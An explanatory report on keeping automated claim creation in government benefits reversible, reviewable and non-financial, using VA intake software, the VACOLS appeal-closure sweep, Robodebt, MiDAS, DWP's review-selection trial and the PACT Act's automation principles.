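# Keeping AI-driven claim creation reversible and reviewable in government benefits administration

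## What is claim creation, and what does the software do?

Benefits agencies pay pensions, disability compensation and similar support to people who apply and qualify. Before anyone can work on an application, the agency has to open an official record of it, a step called claim creation or claim establishment. The record holds the claimant's identity, the type of claim, the date the application arrived and the conditions or grounds claimed. Clerks used to type all of this in, but in some agencies software now does much of it, and somebody has to decide what the software may do without asking a person first. One design principle is that the software should take no action against a claimant that can't be undone, moves money or can't be reviewed.

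The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is the best-documented case. Its Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) runs a disability compensation programme that paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. These figures come from *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), congressional testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

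### One application, start to finish

Suppose a veteran applies for compensation for a bad knee. The first step is *receipt*. The law requires a complete application on a prescribed form, which VA accepts on paper, by fax, by email or as an upload. Everything the veteran sends together goes into an online mailroom, the Centralized Mail Portal, as one "mail packet". At *claim creation*, the packet becomes a claim in the Veterans Benefits Management System (VBMS), the case system where staff do most of their work. The next step is *development*, in which staff or software collect service and treatment records and order a medical examination if the records are insufficient.

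A rating specialist makes the *decision* about whether military service caused or worsened the knee trouble and how badly it disables the veteran. The severity is expressed as a percentage, called the disability rating, which represents an average loss of earning capacity. The *award* sets the amount and start date of payments based on the decision. VA sends *notice* of the outcome, and a veteran who disagrees can *appeal*.

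A benefit's start date, called the effective date, is often the day VA received the claim, so a veteran who waits a year for a decision can still collect for that year. But if an application never becomes a claim, the veteran collects nothing until somebody finds the application.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Unidentifiable Mail Certification Process* (2026) describes a Vietnam-era veteran who applied on 20 June 2023 for compensation related to prostate cancer and enclosed discharge papers and medical records. Eight days later, VBA staff marked the packet "unidentifiable", although it contained a Social Security number and a date of birth. VA underpaid the veteran as a result. People made that mistake, but they see such packets only after the automated mailroom has failed to identify them.

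### What goes into the record

When VA announced its mail software under Secretary Robert Wilkie, the software read incoming documents and routed them to the employees who handled the next step. By April 2024, it was also creating claims. *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* (Gatti, 2024), a slide deck by the acting director of VBA's automation office, lists what the software did by then: take the packet as page images, extract typed and handwritten text, classify the documents, work out which actions the packet called for, and create the claim. Gatti's list should also include the date of receipt, since every claim has one.

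| Part of the record | What happens at intake | What depends on it later |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The software matches the sender to a veteran's profile or creates a new profile | Which electronic folder receives the evidence, and whose claim it is |
| Type of claim | The software selects it from the contents of the packet | The procedure that staff and software follow |
| Date of receipt | The record takes the day the application arrived | Often the effective date, and with it the back pay |
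| Conditions claimed | The software extracts the veteran's wording and assigns it to a category | Which medical evidence the software looks for, which examination it orders, what the specialist decides |
| Special issues | The software adds labels | Which regional office gets the claim |
| Priority flashes | The software adds markers for veterans in high-risk circumstances | How soon somebody looks at the claim |
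| Address, representative, dependants | The software updates them where the packet calls for it | Where letters go and, for dependants, how much VA owes |

VA calls a claimed condition a "contention". Contentions are probably the hardest part to get right, because veterans describe the same illness in many ways. The software should file "ringing in both ears" under tinnitus. If it files the phrase under hearing loss instead, the later search of the medical records will be for the wrong condition, and a rating specialist won't encounter the error until well into the process.

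An error in the claimant's identity does more damage, because everything else then goes in the wrong place. VA OIG explains that when automation cannot conclusively identify a person, attach the packet to an existing folder or create a new folder, it diverts the packet to contractors. Contractors may not declare a packet unidentifiable, so the packets they cannot identify go to VBA staff. Staff must search several databases, and call if the packet gives a phone number or write if it gives only a return address. Before VBA can give up on a packet, the rules require a supervisor to repeat the search and a records officer to confirm that both the staff member and the supervisor have signed off.

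### How much of the intake the software handles

Gatti's April 2024 slides report that over 70% of claims were established within 24 hours of the mail's arrival, with "digital workers" running around the clock and more than 10 million packets processed to date. The 70% figure is now dated. It also measures only speed, so it doesn't show how many of those claims a person had handled.

Seven months later, VBA's *VSO Mail Call* (2024), a briefing for the veterans' service organisations that help people file, reported 111,850 compensation and pension packets in the mail inventory on 18 November, up from 99,346 on 11 October. Uploads could sit in the mail portal for more than 40 days. These figures are compatible with the earlier account because claims that software opens overnight never join the inventory of packets it cannot handle.

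Packets dropped out of the automatic route for mostly mundane reasons. In VBA's figures for October 2024, the most common reason, at 27.5%, was a document that the automation did not cover, such as a form meant for another part of VA. A claimant can therefore complete the application correctly and still drop out because of another document in the packet. Other reasons were a missing file number (10.7%), papers from more than one veteran in the same packet (9.4%), and an outdated, altered or partial form (6.7%). Only 2.3% came from a failure to match the sender to any veteran. VBA did not state whether these are shares of all packets or only of those that dropped out.

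The inspector general has newer figures, for 2025, but they can't be used to update the 70% figure. VA received over nine million packets that year, and nearly 69,000 of them, less than 1%, reached VBA staff for manual review. Contractors see the diverted packets first, and the count omits whatever they resolved, so the other 99% were not all automated. The inspector general also counted packets, some of which contain only evidence for an existing claim, whereas Gatti counted claims.

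### Rules, classifiers and agents

People use "AI" for all of this, which hides differences that matter a great deal for anyone trying to check the work.

Some of the software consists of fixed if-then rules written by a person. One example is VBA's rule for creating a new veteran profile, as described in the 2024 briefing. The packet must contain either a disability application on which the veteran has ticked "No" beside the question about earlier claims, or a form that appoints a representative and gives the veteran's full name, date of birth and Social Security number. The date of birth must fall on or after 1 October 1956. The packet must also not contain any of a list of other documents, among them returned mail and supplemental claims, which would suggest that VA already has a record of this person. The briefing gives no reason for the 1956 cut-off, which excludes nearly every Vietnam-era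 veteran without a profile from automatic profile creation. But anyone can read the rule, see that it has this effect, and argue about it. Robotic process automation also follows fixed rules. It makes the same entries in existing systems that a clerk would make, in an order set in advance.

The software uses machine learning to read documents. Engineers train a model on many examples until it can turn a scanned page into text, recognise a form, or assign a phrase to a medical category. Nobody wrote a rule for what "ringing in both ears" means, so when the output is wrong, a reviewer has to compare it with the page. VA's intake combines machine learning with rules. A model extracts a birth date from the form and a rule then acts on it, so one misread digit can create a wrong record even when the rule is sound.

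Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary or a draft, while an agentic system also chooses its own sequence of steps towards a goal. VA has at least one generative component in its claims work. In an undated interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*, Becky Lindstrom, who directs VBA's Office of Benefits Automation, said that her office uses a large language model inside a "rules-based process with some robotic process automation functionality". She did not say what the model does there, but a model inside fixed rules cannot determine what happens next.

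### The tools that take over after creation

Once a claim exists, the main tool is Automated Decision Support (ADS), which VBA first piloted at a single station in 2021. Decision support means the software gathers or summarises evidence for an official, who makes the decision.

ADS first checks whether it should handle the claim. According to Gatti's slides, the claim goes to a human processor if VA has already denied the same condition, the veteran has a dishonourable discharge, the service treatment records are missing, or the veteran's profile is highly sensitive. Claims for conditions with their own specialist queue, such as the nerve disease ALS or the effects of military sexual trauma, also go to people, as do claims with certain wording, such as the word "tort".

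For claims that pass, the software retrieves data from VA hospitals and the veteran's earlier submissions, searches them for diagnoses, symptoms and treatment related to the official rating criteria, and lists the results in a summary document by relevance and recency. In April 2024 it could do this for 171 diagnostic codes. If the software finds enough relevant evidence from a defined period, it marks the claim "Ready for Decision" and routes it to a rating specialist. Otherwise, it orders a medical examination through the same system that staff use, sometimes within a day of claim creation. As a safeguard, VBA designed the software to order an examination only if it has reviewed every contention in the claim.

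Neither branch grants or refuses anything, but both have consequences, since one calls a veteran to an appointment and the other tells a specialist that the file is complete. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), AFGE, the union that represents VBA's claims processors, complained to Congress in July 2026 that automated screening of private medical records gets contentions wrong, adds information about conditions the veteran is not claiming, and declares some claims ready to rate when they are not. The union has its members' jobs to protect, but its account is still good evidence that these errors occur. It gave no counts, so the account doesn't show how often they happen.

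A narrower tool helps draft memos on toxic exposure. The PACT Act of 2022 expanded benefits for veterans harmed by burn pits and other toxic substances, and many of the resulting claims need a memo describing the veteran's exposure. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, VA's press secretary said that a memo could take 30 to 60 minutes by hand and that machine learning now fills in portions of the draft, without deciding anything about the claim. In July 2026, Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, said the pre-filled material includes links to its source documents, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*. A claims processor who doubts an entry can open the source and check it.

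Agentic AI is still at the planning stage. VA's 2025 AI use case inventory, its annual public list of AI systems, has 367 entries. Nextgov/FCW reported that 28 of them concern benefits processing and that most of those are not yet in use. One of these is AICES, which VA calls an agentic tool. It would index a veteran's health and service records, including evidence of diagnosis, severity and connection to service, to help VA make more use of "Acceptable Clinical Evidence", a procedure that lets an examiner work from existing records instead of seeing the veteran. VA expects fewer unnecessary in-person examinations as a result. The most important question here is whether AICES could itself order an examination or dispense with one, and the description that Nextgov/FCW quoted, which is of an indexing tool, does not answer it.

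VA plans to use AI for more than indexing. Its strategy *Building the Future* (October 2025) prioritizes redesigning major workflows around AI and automation, and VA expects AI to do more of the document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". That last term could mean a draft for an official to rework, or a provisional outcome that an official merely confirms. Thomas warned Congress that even the designers of generative systems may not fully understand how those systems produce their outputs, which could limit VA's ability to detect errors.

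### The principle in its three parts

An action is *reversible* if the agency can fully undo its effects on the claimant in time, which takes more than correcting a database entry. It is *financial* if it starts, stops, changes or recovers a payment. It is *reviewable* if the claimant is told about it, a record shows the reasons for it, and a person with authority can examine and change it. Under the principle, software may act alone only if the action is reversible, reviewable and not financial.

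Opening a claim seems easy to reverse, because it moves no money and staff can correct the entry. Updating a veteran's dependants is less simple. Gatti's slides present faster updates as a way to make benefit entitlements more accurate, so a change that looks clerical can alter a payment. The slides do not show whether the software changes the payment itself or leaves that to staff.

The parts of the principle appear in separate official statements, some covered more fully than others. The principle as a whole is best read as a summary of those statements, not as any agency's policy.

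Review has the most support. The Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees VA technology, wrote in July 2026 that VA needs guardrails so that AI does not make decisions without human oversight or transparency. Veterans Affairs Canada tells applicants that its claim summary tool does not change their rights to review and appeal. The Department of Labor's AI inventory page lists no tool for opening claims. The closest tool it lists extracts data from forms for continuing benefits and identifies the cases that need human review.

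VA addresses payments only indirectly. Its officials told a House committee in April 2026 that human reviewers make the final decisions (Government Executive, 2026), and Orifici said in July that VA personnel decide all claims. Since an award follows a decision, that would keep software from awarding payments. But GAO's testimony at the same July hearing cited an inspector general's review of automated decisions on claims for service-connected deaths, so "all" is too strong. VA's model for spotting fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details is a better example of limits on software. Thomas said the model identifies suspicious changes and refers them to investigators.

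The nearest thing to reversibility is a change in how VBA handles unidentifiable mail. Its manual used to require staff to archive this mail after a year. VBA dropped the requirement in June 2026, and the packets now stay visible in the portal indefinitely, so someone may still find a veteran's lost application.

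## What makes an automated action hard to undo, and what has gone wrong?

Finding a lost application years later corrects the record, but by then the veteran has gone without the money and may no longer have a legal right to all of it.

### Three senses of "reversible"

People who call an automated action reversible often mean that somebody can change the entry back, which is a weak test because it's true of almost everything in a modern case system. A stricter test is whether the law still lets the agency act on the corrected entry. Benefits law sets many deadlines because an agency that had to reopen any decision forever could never finish one. The strictest test is whether the claimant can end up in the position they would have been in without the error.

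Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how quickly anyone notices that it was wrong. Suppose software wrongly stops a tenant's housing support in January. The tenant complains, and in April the agency corrects the entry and pays every missed month, as the law allows. But the landlord evicted the tenant in March, so the tenant is still homeless even though the database is now correct and the agency owes nothing. If somebody had caught the error within a week, the agency could have undone all of it.

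### A form with the wrong date

Suppose a veteran's application reaches VA on 10 March, but the software records its arrival as 10 June. Compensation normally starts on the first day of the month after the effective date, so the wrong date would delay the start of payments from 1 April to 1 July. If VA later grants a benefit of $1,000 a month, the veteran loses $3,000.

While the claim is pending, a clerk can change June to March and nobody loses anything. After the decision, the remedy depends on how much time has passed. Congress created the present review system in 2017, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (2018) proposed the rules to implement it. For one year after VA sends notice of a decision, the veteran can ask a more senior employee to review the same file, submit a supplemental claim with new evidence, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Section 5110 of title 38, the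 statute on effective dates, preserves the original claim date in all three cases, so a veteran who wins gets the full $3,000.

Once the year has passed, the decision is final. The veteran can still file a supplemental claim, but any benefit it wins generally runs only from the day VA receives it, so it won't cover earlier months. The remaining option is to ask VA to revise the decision for "clear and unmistakable error" under section 5109A. This request has no deadline, and if it succeeds, it has the same effect as if VA had decided correctly the first time. But the standard is strict. The veteran must show, from the record as it stood when VA made the decision, that the error changed the outcome and that reasonable people could not dispute it.

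The $3,000 then depends on what the file contains. A scanned page with a mailroom stamp of 10 March is good evidence. If the only date in the file is the one the software entered, the veteran has very little evidence. A fax receipt kept at home probably doesn't help, because it was never part of the record.

| When the veteran notices | Can staff correct the entry? | What the law allows | Likely result |
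|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Yes | A simple correction | Full payment from 1 April |
| Within a year of the decision notice | Yes | A review that keeps 10 March as the claim date | $3,000, late |
| After a year, with a March stamp in the file | Yes | Revision for clear and unmistakable error | Probably $3,000, later still |
| After a year, with only the June date in the file | Yes | The same request, with little to support it | Probably nothing |

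A veteran who recovers the $3,000 still gets no interest on it. In an August 2026 order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which reviews VA's benefit decisions, concluded that a settlement term adding interest and an inflation adjustment to back pay "would likely have been unlawful" (*Mark Freund v. Douglas A. Collins*, 2026, published by LAW.co). Federal agencies don't owe interest unless Congress has agreed to it, so a veteran who borrowed on a credit card to cover those three months isn't repaid for the card's interest.

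Wrong dates are also hard to spot, because a claim can have several plausible dates. Keller (2026) notes in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims* that a veteran who files online sets the effective date by starting the form, and then has 365 days to finish it. So the file may show the day the veteran started the form, the day they submitted it and the day the software opened the claim. All three look reasonable in a date field, but the earliest is usually the one worth money. As an illustration, if one in a thousand of the 3.11 million claims in fiscal year 2026 had the wrong date, that would affect about 3,100 veterans.

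### Money at one remove

Software that stops a payment or issues a debt notice is plainly taking a financial action. The misdated form shows that software can also reduce a payment without touching a payment system. A rating specialist decides the claim, so VA can truthfully say that a person made the decision. But the specialist was assessing the veteran's knee. If the specialist takes the date of receipt from the record, as any busy person would, the date the software entered results in a smaller payment.

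A more workable reading of the principle treats a step as financial if a different output would change what the claimant gets and nobody checks that output against its source before payment. The date of receipt is then financial unless somebody compares it with the page, whereas the order in which a summary lists medical records usually isn't. Counting every step that might eventually affect a payment would forbid nearly all automation, because nearly every step in a benefits agency might do so.

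### Reviewable on paper

A right of appeal does not ensure that a claimant can challenge a decision effectively. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the ways a challenge can fail into five types. A claimant may not know why the decision went against them. They may get an explanation they can't check, such as "your reported income was too high" without the income figures the agency used. They may have evidence but nowhere to submit it. The appeal body may apply no clear standard. Or the claimant may win but nothing changes, as when an office admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

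Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025, by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Of the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. These win rates deserve little weight, and the five types are more useful. Only 11 resolved cases involved no access, and Stewart did all the coding alone. A borderline case counted as partial access if the challengers could state specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. Stewart attributes the gap largely to selection and makes no causal claim.

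Sometimes the claimant never learns that an automated action has happened. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites earlier reports of US state governments giving no notice of algorithmic decisions, explaining them poorly, or omitting information about how to appeal. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) observes that many government systems produce outputs without recording the legal rules and data behind them. A reviewer then has to reconstruct the decision by hand, if that's possible at all.

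A right to review also helps people less the longer it takes to use. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that inaccurate decisions and prolonged appeals have left veterans without benefits. Whether software or staff made those mistakes, an error at claim creation has to go through the same appeals.

### Missed grounds and duplicate claims

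Suppose a veteran files a claim for knee, back and tinnitus conditions, and the software extracts only the knee and back. VA decides those two correctly and sends an accurate letter, so the veteran can catch the error only by noticing that tinnitus is missing. If they notice two years later and apply again for tinnitus, VA will by default date the claim from the new application. The veteran can argue that VA never decided the original tinnitus claim, since the first form named it, but somebody has to know to make that argument.

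A duplicate claim leaves nothing missing and is easy to undo, but undoing it carelessly can cause harm. Suppose the veteran faxes an application in March, hears nothing, and uploads the same form in June, so the software opens two claims. If a clerk closes the March claim as a duplicate, the veteran has the same $3,000 problem as before, and any evidence attached to that claim may be overlooked too.

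### The appeals that VA's software closed

The best evidence of what a wrong closure does comes from VA's older appeals system, which covers claims first decided before 19 February 2019. A veteran who disagreed with a decision notified VA, which replied with a "statement of the case". To go on to the Board, the veteran had to send a Substantive Appeal form within 60 days of that statement or a year of the original decision notice, whichever was later. Staff logged the form in a tracking database, VACOLS.

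The database also had an automatic "sweep", which the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims described in *Mark Freund and Mary S. Mathewson v. Denis McDonough* in October 2022. The sweep closed an appeal on the first day of a month if the deadline had passed and the database showed no Substantive Appeal. VA did not tell the claimant. The rule was simple and involved no machine learning. It was flawed because it checked whether staff had logged the form rather than whether the veteran had sent it, which was the legal question.

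J. Roni Freund, an Army veteran, was appealing the denial of her claim for post-traumatic stress disorder. VA issued its statement on 25 January 2020 and received her form on 13 March, within the deadline. Under the sweep's formula, her appeal was due to close on 1 April. It stayed closed until July 2021, and VA reopened it only after she had gone to court. Marvin Mathewson sent his form in December 2017 and died in December 2020 with his appeal still closed. His widow, Mary, took it over.

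VA attributed the closures to "human error", whereas WFDD's *Thousands of veterans who had their disability appeals abruptly closed* (2026) blames computer errors. Both explanations are fair, because a person or system at intake failed to identify the form, and the software then closed the appeal because of that omission, without anyone looking at the file.

VA argued that it already had a way of catching these mistakes. Three employees look through a claimant's folder as they gather evidence, rate a claim and authorise an award, so one of them might find the missed form. But if the claimant has no other business with VA, nobody has a reason to open the folder. VA's lawyer eventually conceded that no procedure existed solely to find missed forms, although in March 2018 the inspector general had recommended a plan to prevent premature closures.

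VA did not count the possible errors until the court questioned it. Among appeals closed between May 2017 and January 2022, it found 5,456 whose files showed that a Substantive Appeal might have arrived. In 3,806 of them, or 69.8%, the claimant had filed on time. VA checked only the files with signs of a form, so this is not the sweep's overall error rate, and most closures may have been correct. VA's lawyer said that the "vast majority" were, but VA had done no research that could support this.

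The problem turned out to be much older. When the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims certified the class in *Mark Freund, et al. v. Douglas A. Collins* (2026), the case covered 28,258 files that a search had flagged, with closures from December 1990 to February 2025. If the 2022 rate held for these files, nearly 20,000 would be wrongful closures, but that is a guess because the older files may be quite different.

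Under the settlement, staff must read all 28,258 files within 18 months and reopen every appeal that contains a timely form. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Notice of proposed settlement agreement for VA benefits claimants* (2026) adds that claimants on up to 64,599 other files will get a letter saying they can ask for a review. U.S. Medicine reported that as many as 90,000 appeals could be reopened, which is roughly the sum of the two groups. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because neither group consists only of wrongful closures and people in the larger group have to respond to the letter.

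The court approved the settlement on 19 August 2026, more than five years after the first filing. The case passes the weakest test of reversibility, because VA can reactivate a closed appeal and always could. The law allows this, and a reopened appeal takes the place in the Board's queue set by its original date. Restoring the claimants is harder. One class member objected that the settlement did nothing about the delay, and asked for interest and for a third of the Board's docket to be reserved. The court refused both requests. The petitioners had also warned that evidence could disappear while appeals sat closed. In 2022 the court considered that risk too speculative to rule on, but it seems a real danger for an appeal closed in the 1990s. Freund died in July 2022 and Mary Mathewson in February 2025, both before their case was settled.

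Review was the most clearly missing of the principle's three limits. A closure letter telling claimants to get in touch if they had already sent the form would have let many of them correct the mistake within weeks.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme moved money directly. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people who had supposedly been overpaid social security, then demanded repayment.

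Many of these benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. To compare the two, the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. Suppose someone was out of work for the first half of a year, correctly reported no income while on benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 without work, so the software calculates an overpayment that never happened. The method works for people with steady incomes, but they are the least likely to move on and off benefits.

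Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* says the scheme ran with "little to no human oversight". Review was available in principle, and some recipients won at a tribunal, where some members found that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed those rulings nor stopped averaging, so each win helped only the person who brought the case. This fits Stewart's last type of failure, a successful challenge that corrects nothing, if one looks at the scheme as a whole.

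In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. According to the court's 2021 judgment in the class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had repaid roughly A$751 million. TRT World mistakenly reports the A$1.76 billion demanded as the amount recovered.

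The government agreed to refund what people had paid and to drop the remaining debts. In June 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million, which had to cover both interest for certain group members and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. For many people, this achieved the first sense of reversibility and most of the second, because their debts were dropped, their money was refunded, and they received some interest, which is more than a US veteran would get.

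It did not make up for the harm the demands had done to people in the meantime. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused at least three known suicides. New evidence from the inquiry led the claimants to appeal the first settlement. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced another A$475 million, this time as compensation for harm. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the whole package at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

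About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each, though individual payments may differ widely. Services Australia had sent notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, but anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 lost the right to claim. Fewer than a third as many people registered as the 433,000 who had unlawful debts, though some of those 433,000 may not have been eligible. When people have to ask for a remedy, many will not get it, and those whose lives the scheme disrupted most are probably more likely to miss out.

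The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the two settlements and all A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts, even the money the government never collected. It is a better measure of the scheme's size than of what people received.

All three limits were missing to some degree, and the financial one was missing entirely, because the software's calculation became a demand for money. If an official had needed to obtain the actual fortnightly earnings before raising each debt, the scheme could not have issued most of the false debts, but it would also have lost most of its speed.

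### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of wrongdoing. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which checked claimants' reports against employers' wage records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS, like Robodebt, could spread those wages evenly across the weeks and attribute income to weeks when the claimant had none.

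After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't answer, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud with no human involvement. The claimant then had to repay the benefits and owed a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. The agency collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

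The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. By its own count, published in 2017, about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were about 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. Thousands of false accusations therefore got through despite a human check. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between their error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

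Claimants who wanted damages as well as their money back faced a deadline. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan argued that they had given notice of their lawsuit too late. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the deadline ran from the day the agency first took a person's money, rather than from the earlier fraud notice. Under that rule, two of the three lead plaintiffs had given notice in time, but the third had not. The court held in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, nearly a decade after the system's launch.

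MiDAS breached the financial limit as clearly as Robodebt did. Claimants could appeal, but notices sent to accounts they no longer used gave them little warning. A refund also does not undo the harm of a fraud finding that has already led to an emptied bank account or come up in a job application.

### Does it matter if software only picks the cases?

After Robodebt and MiDAS, the obvious safeguard is to let software prepare decisions but not make them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) takes this position. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to check. Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit, and the checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, look for fraud and incorrect payments. DWP said that staff will always decide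 the selected cases, and that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

When the model selects a claim for review, the review burdens the claimant even if an official finds nothing wrong. Claimants have to produce documents and explain their finances, and closing the case doesn't make up for the time and worry. Selection itself moves no money and changes nothing in the claim, so in a narrow sense it is easy to reverse, but claimants who fail to respond to the review can lose payments.

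How much this matters depends on how often the reviews find errors. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. If so, nearly four in five people go through a review that finds no error. The figure is the group's own and describes the review programme, so it doesn't measure how well the new model selects cases.

The 21% rate can support an argument for the model. If 21% of reviews find an error, finding 1,000 claims with errors takes about 4,760 reviews, and about 3,760 of the people reviewed have correct payments. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, finding the same 1,000 errors would take about 2,380 reviews, and only about 1,380 people with correct payments would be reviewed. People who object to unnecessary reviews should therefore want better selection, provided DWP uses it to do fewer reviews and not just to find more errors.

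A harder objection to answer is that those 1,380 people may come disproportionately from certain groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK. A model that learns from past cases may repeat this pattern, and a lower total would not help a disabled claimant whom it selects year after year. DWP's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply to the trial, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

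Claimants can't easily check any of this themselves. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, which is reasonable up to a point because publishing them would help people who commit fraud avoid selection. As a result, claimants can contest a review's conclusion but have no good way to contest being selected for it. DWP could test the selection without revealing the criteria by also reviewing a random sample of claims and publishing, for each group of claimants, how often the reviews from each method found nothing.

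## Which laws and rules limit what automation may do?

DWP has promised that staff will always decide the cases its model selects, but this is a policy, which the department can change. UK law wouldn't prevent that change, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for operating it.

Other laws are stricter, though they restrict different things. Some forbid software to make decisions alone, some allow it if the claimant can ask a person to review the decision, and some only require the agency to test the software and record the results. Nearly all of them were written to govern decisions, but a claim-creation tool finishes its work long before any decision.

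### The principles Congress wrote for VA

The PACT Act, which became law in August 2022, gave VA a large new workload and money for software to help with it. Section 701(b) of the act, published as U.S. Congress' *117th Congress Public Law 168*, lists nine principles for automating claims. Several encourage automation to make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, while others limit it. When VA automates how it analyses or decides claims, the process should not be "end-to-end or lack intermediation", so a person should come between the software and the outcome. VA employees should continue to make decisions about "the approval of claims and the granting of benefits". Automation should also not reduce claimants' due process (fair procedure) rights or VA's duties to assist and notify them.

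The sentence that introduces these principles sets out what a plan must contain, not how VA must behave. VA had to send Congress a five-year plan for modernising VBA's computer systems, and the plan had to describe "how the Secretary intends to incorporate the following principles". The law uses "shall" for the plan but "should" for every principle. Section 701(a) lets VA pay for claims automation from a special fund, and it doesn't make that money conditional on the principles either.

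The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In May 2022 the House passed a separate bill, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, which listed nearly identical principles under the heading "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force. That bill also required VA to describe in a plan how it would incorporate the principles. The PACT Act kept the plan requirement but dropped the "Sense of Congress" label.

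There is also an argument that section 701(b) binds VA to the principles it lists. A plan to "incorporate" principles implies that VA will follow them, and Congress is unlikely to have asked for a description of something VA was free to ignore. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) refers to "the principles required by law". But its recommendation was narrower. It told VBA to ask VA's lawyers whether the plan, rather than the automation itself, complied with section 701(b). VBA replied that it had consulted the lawyers before, had now done so again, and was evaluating next steps. VA had also treated the section as a reporting duty earlier. Tellez (2023), testifying for VA in the House, referred to "the report required by Section 701(b)" and called embracing automated decision support one of the section's key principles, although the list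 also includes prohibitions.

The plan-only reading fits the text better. VA must tell Congress honestly how it intends to apply the principles, and Congress can respond with hearings, budget cuts or a firmer law. A veteran who cited section 701(b) to object to an end-to-end automated decision would probably fail. Even the reporting duty is temporary, since the plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and the section doesn't require another one.

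The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) submitted its *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) about seven weeks after the 180-day deadline. An appendix matches each principle to the parts of the plan that address it. For end-to-end automation and employee decisions, the plan describes software that proposes a decision under established rules and a claims processor who reviews it, with "full adjudicative discretion" to accept or modify the result. Elsewhere, the plan sets a long-term goal of automating the whole process, from intake to ratings and awards. The two statements are compatible only if a person still makes a real decision during that process. VA's Office of Inspector General found that the plan did not disclose an existing system that grants some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

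### Approvals or refusals?

The principle about employees mentions approving claims and granting benefits but not refusing them, although a decision "with respect to" an approval can presumably be a refusal. This emphasis is odd, because rules that protect claimants usually focus on refusals.

In Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, a federal regulation requires a person with appropriate expertise to review any decision to deny a requested service or to authorise less of it than the patient asked for. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (June 2026) recommended federal guidance to clarify that this rule covers denials proposed by software, and that automation alone may not deny a request. The regulation is already binding, but the recommendation is not, because MACPAC's role is to advise Congress on Medicaid.

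Engineers can implement a Medicaid-style rule as a grant-or-refer rule, which lets software approve a claim or refer it to a person but never refuse it. VA's automation for survivors' claims works this way, so it would largely satisfy the Medicaid-style rule. But it approves claims, which VA's own principles reserve for employees.

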